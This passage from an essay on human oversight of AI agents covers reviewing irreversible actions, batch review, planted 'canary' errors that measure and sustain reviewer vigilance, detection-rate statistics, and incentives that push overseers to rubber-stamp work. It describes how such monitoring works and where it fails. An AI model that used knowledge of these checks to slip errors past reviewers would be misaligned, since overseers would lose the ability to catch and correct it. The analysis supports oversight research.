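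Having a person review only the actions that can't be undone is a reasonable start. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents its customers had built. At that rate, a person would review eight actions per thousand. But reversible actions can still do harm if nobody notices them in time. The bug that ignored refunds was easy to correct, but a company might have overcharged its customers for months before anyone found it.

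Reviewing work in batches has a similar weakness. The reviewer can see how the parts fit together, which makes some errors easier to find, but she may skim a long batch. People reject plans more often than single commands, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they find more hidden dangers in plans. Showing that would require a test that plants dangers in plans and measures how often reviewers catch them.

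### Planted checks

Planting errors for overseers to catch can reduce habitual approval as well as measure it. It makes mistakes more common, so overseers have more reason to look, and it provides feedback that real errors often don't. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that feedback helps. After the first three tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. The share who did any checking beyond the required minimum stayed at about 92%, so people seem to have checked better rather than more often. Practice from the first round could also explain part of the improvement.

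The benefit of seeing an agent fail may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). If the pattern is real, planting one error a month would do little to keep people alert.

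If the bank plants fakes as often as one file in 50, an officer who handles 60 files a day gets about 1.2 fakes a day, and the bank needs a reliable way to stop the money if he approves one. Even then, estimating one officer's detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 fakes, or 80 working days. Pooling a whole team's results would be faster and would show whether the arrangement works, but not which officer has stopped reading.

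Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge performance. Staff would then have a reason to learn what the fakes look like, so their scores could rise while they missed as many real errors as before. They might also refuse anything unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier raise the same concern about measures against automation bias in general, because wrongly overruling the AI can also violate people's rights. A sound applicant with an irregular income could lose a loan because the officer mistook her application for a test, so the bank should count wrong refusals as well as missed fakes.

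None of these remedies will work if the job rewards approval. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who don't benefit from the approval. Employers control the targets. If the bank expects the loan officer to close 150 files a day, which would take ten hours to read, he can meet the target only by approving files he hasn't read. Finding an overseer who doesn't benefit is hard with coding agents, because the overseer is usually the programmer waiting for the result.
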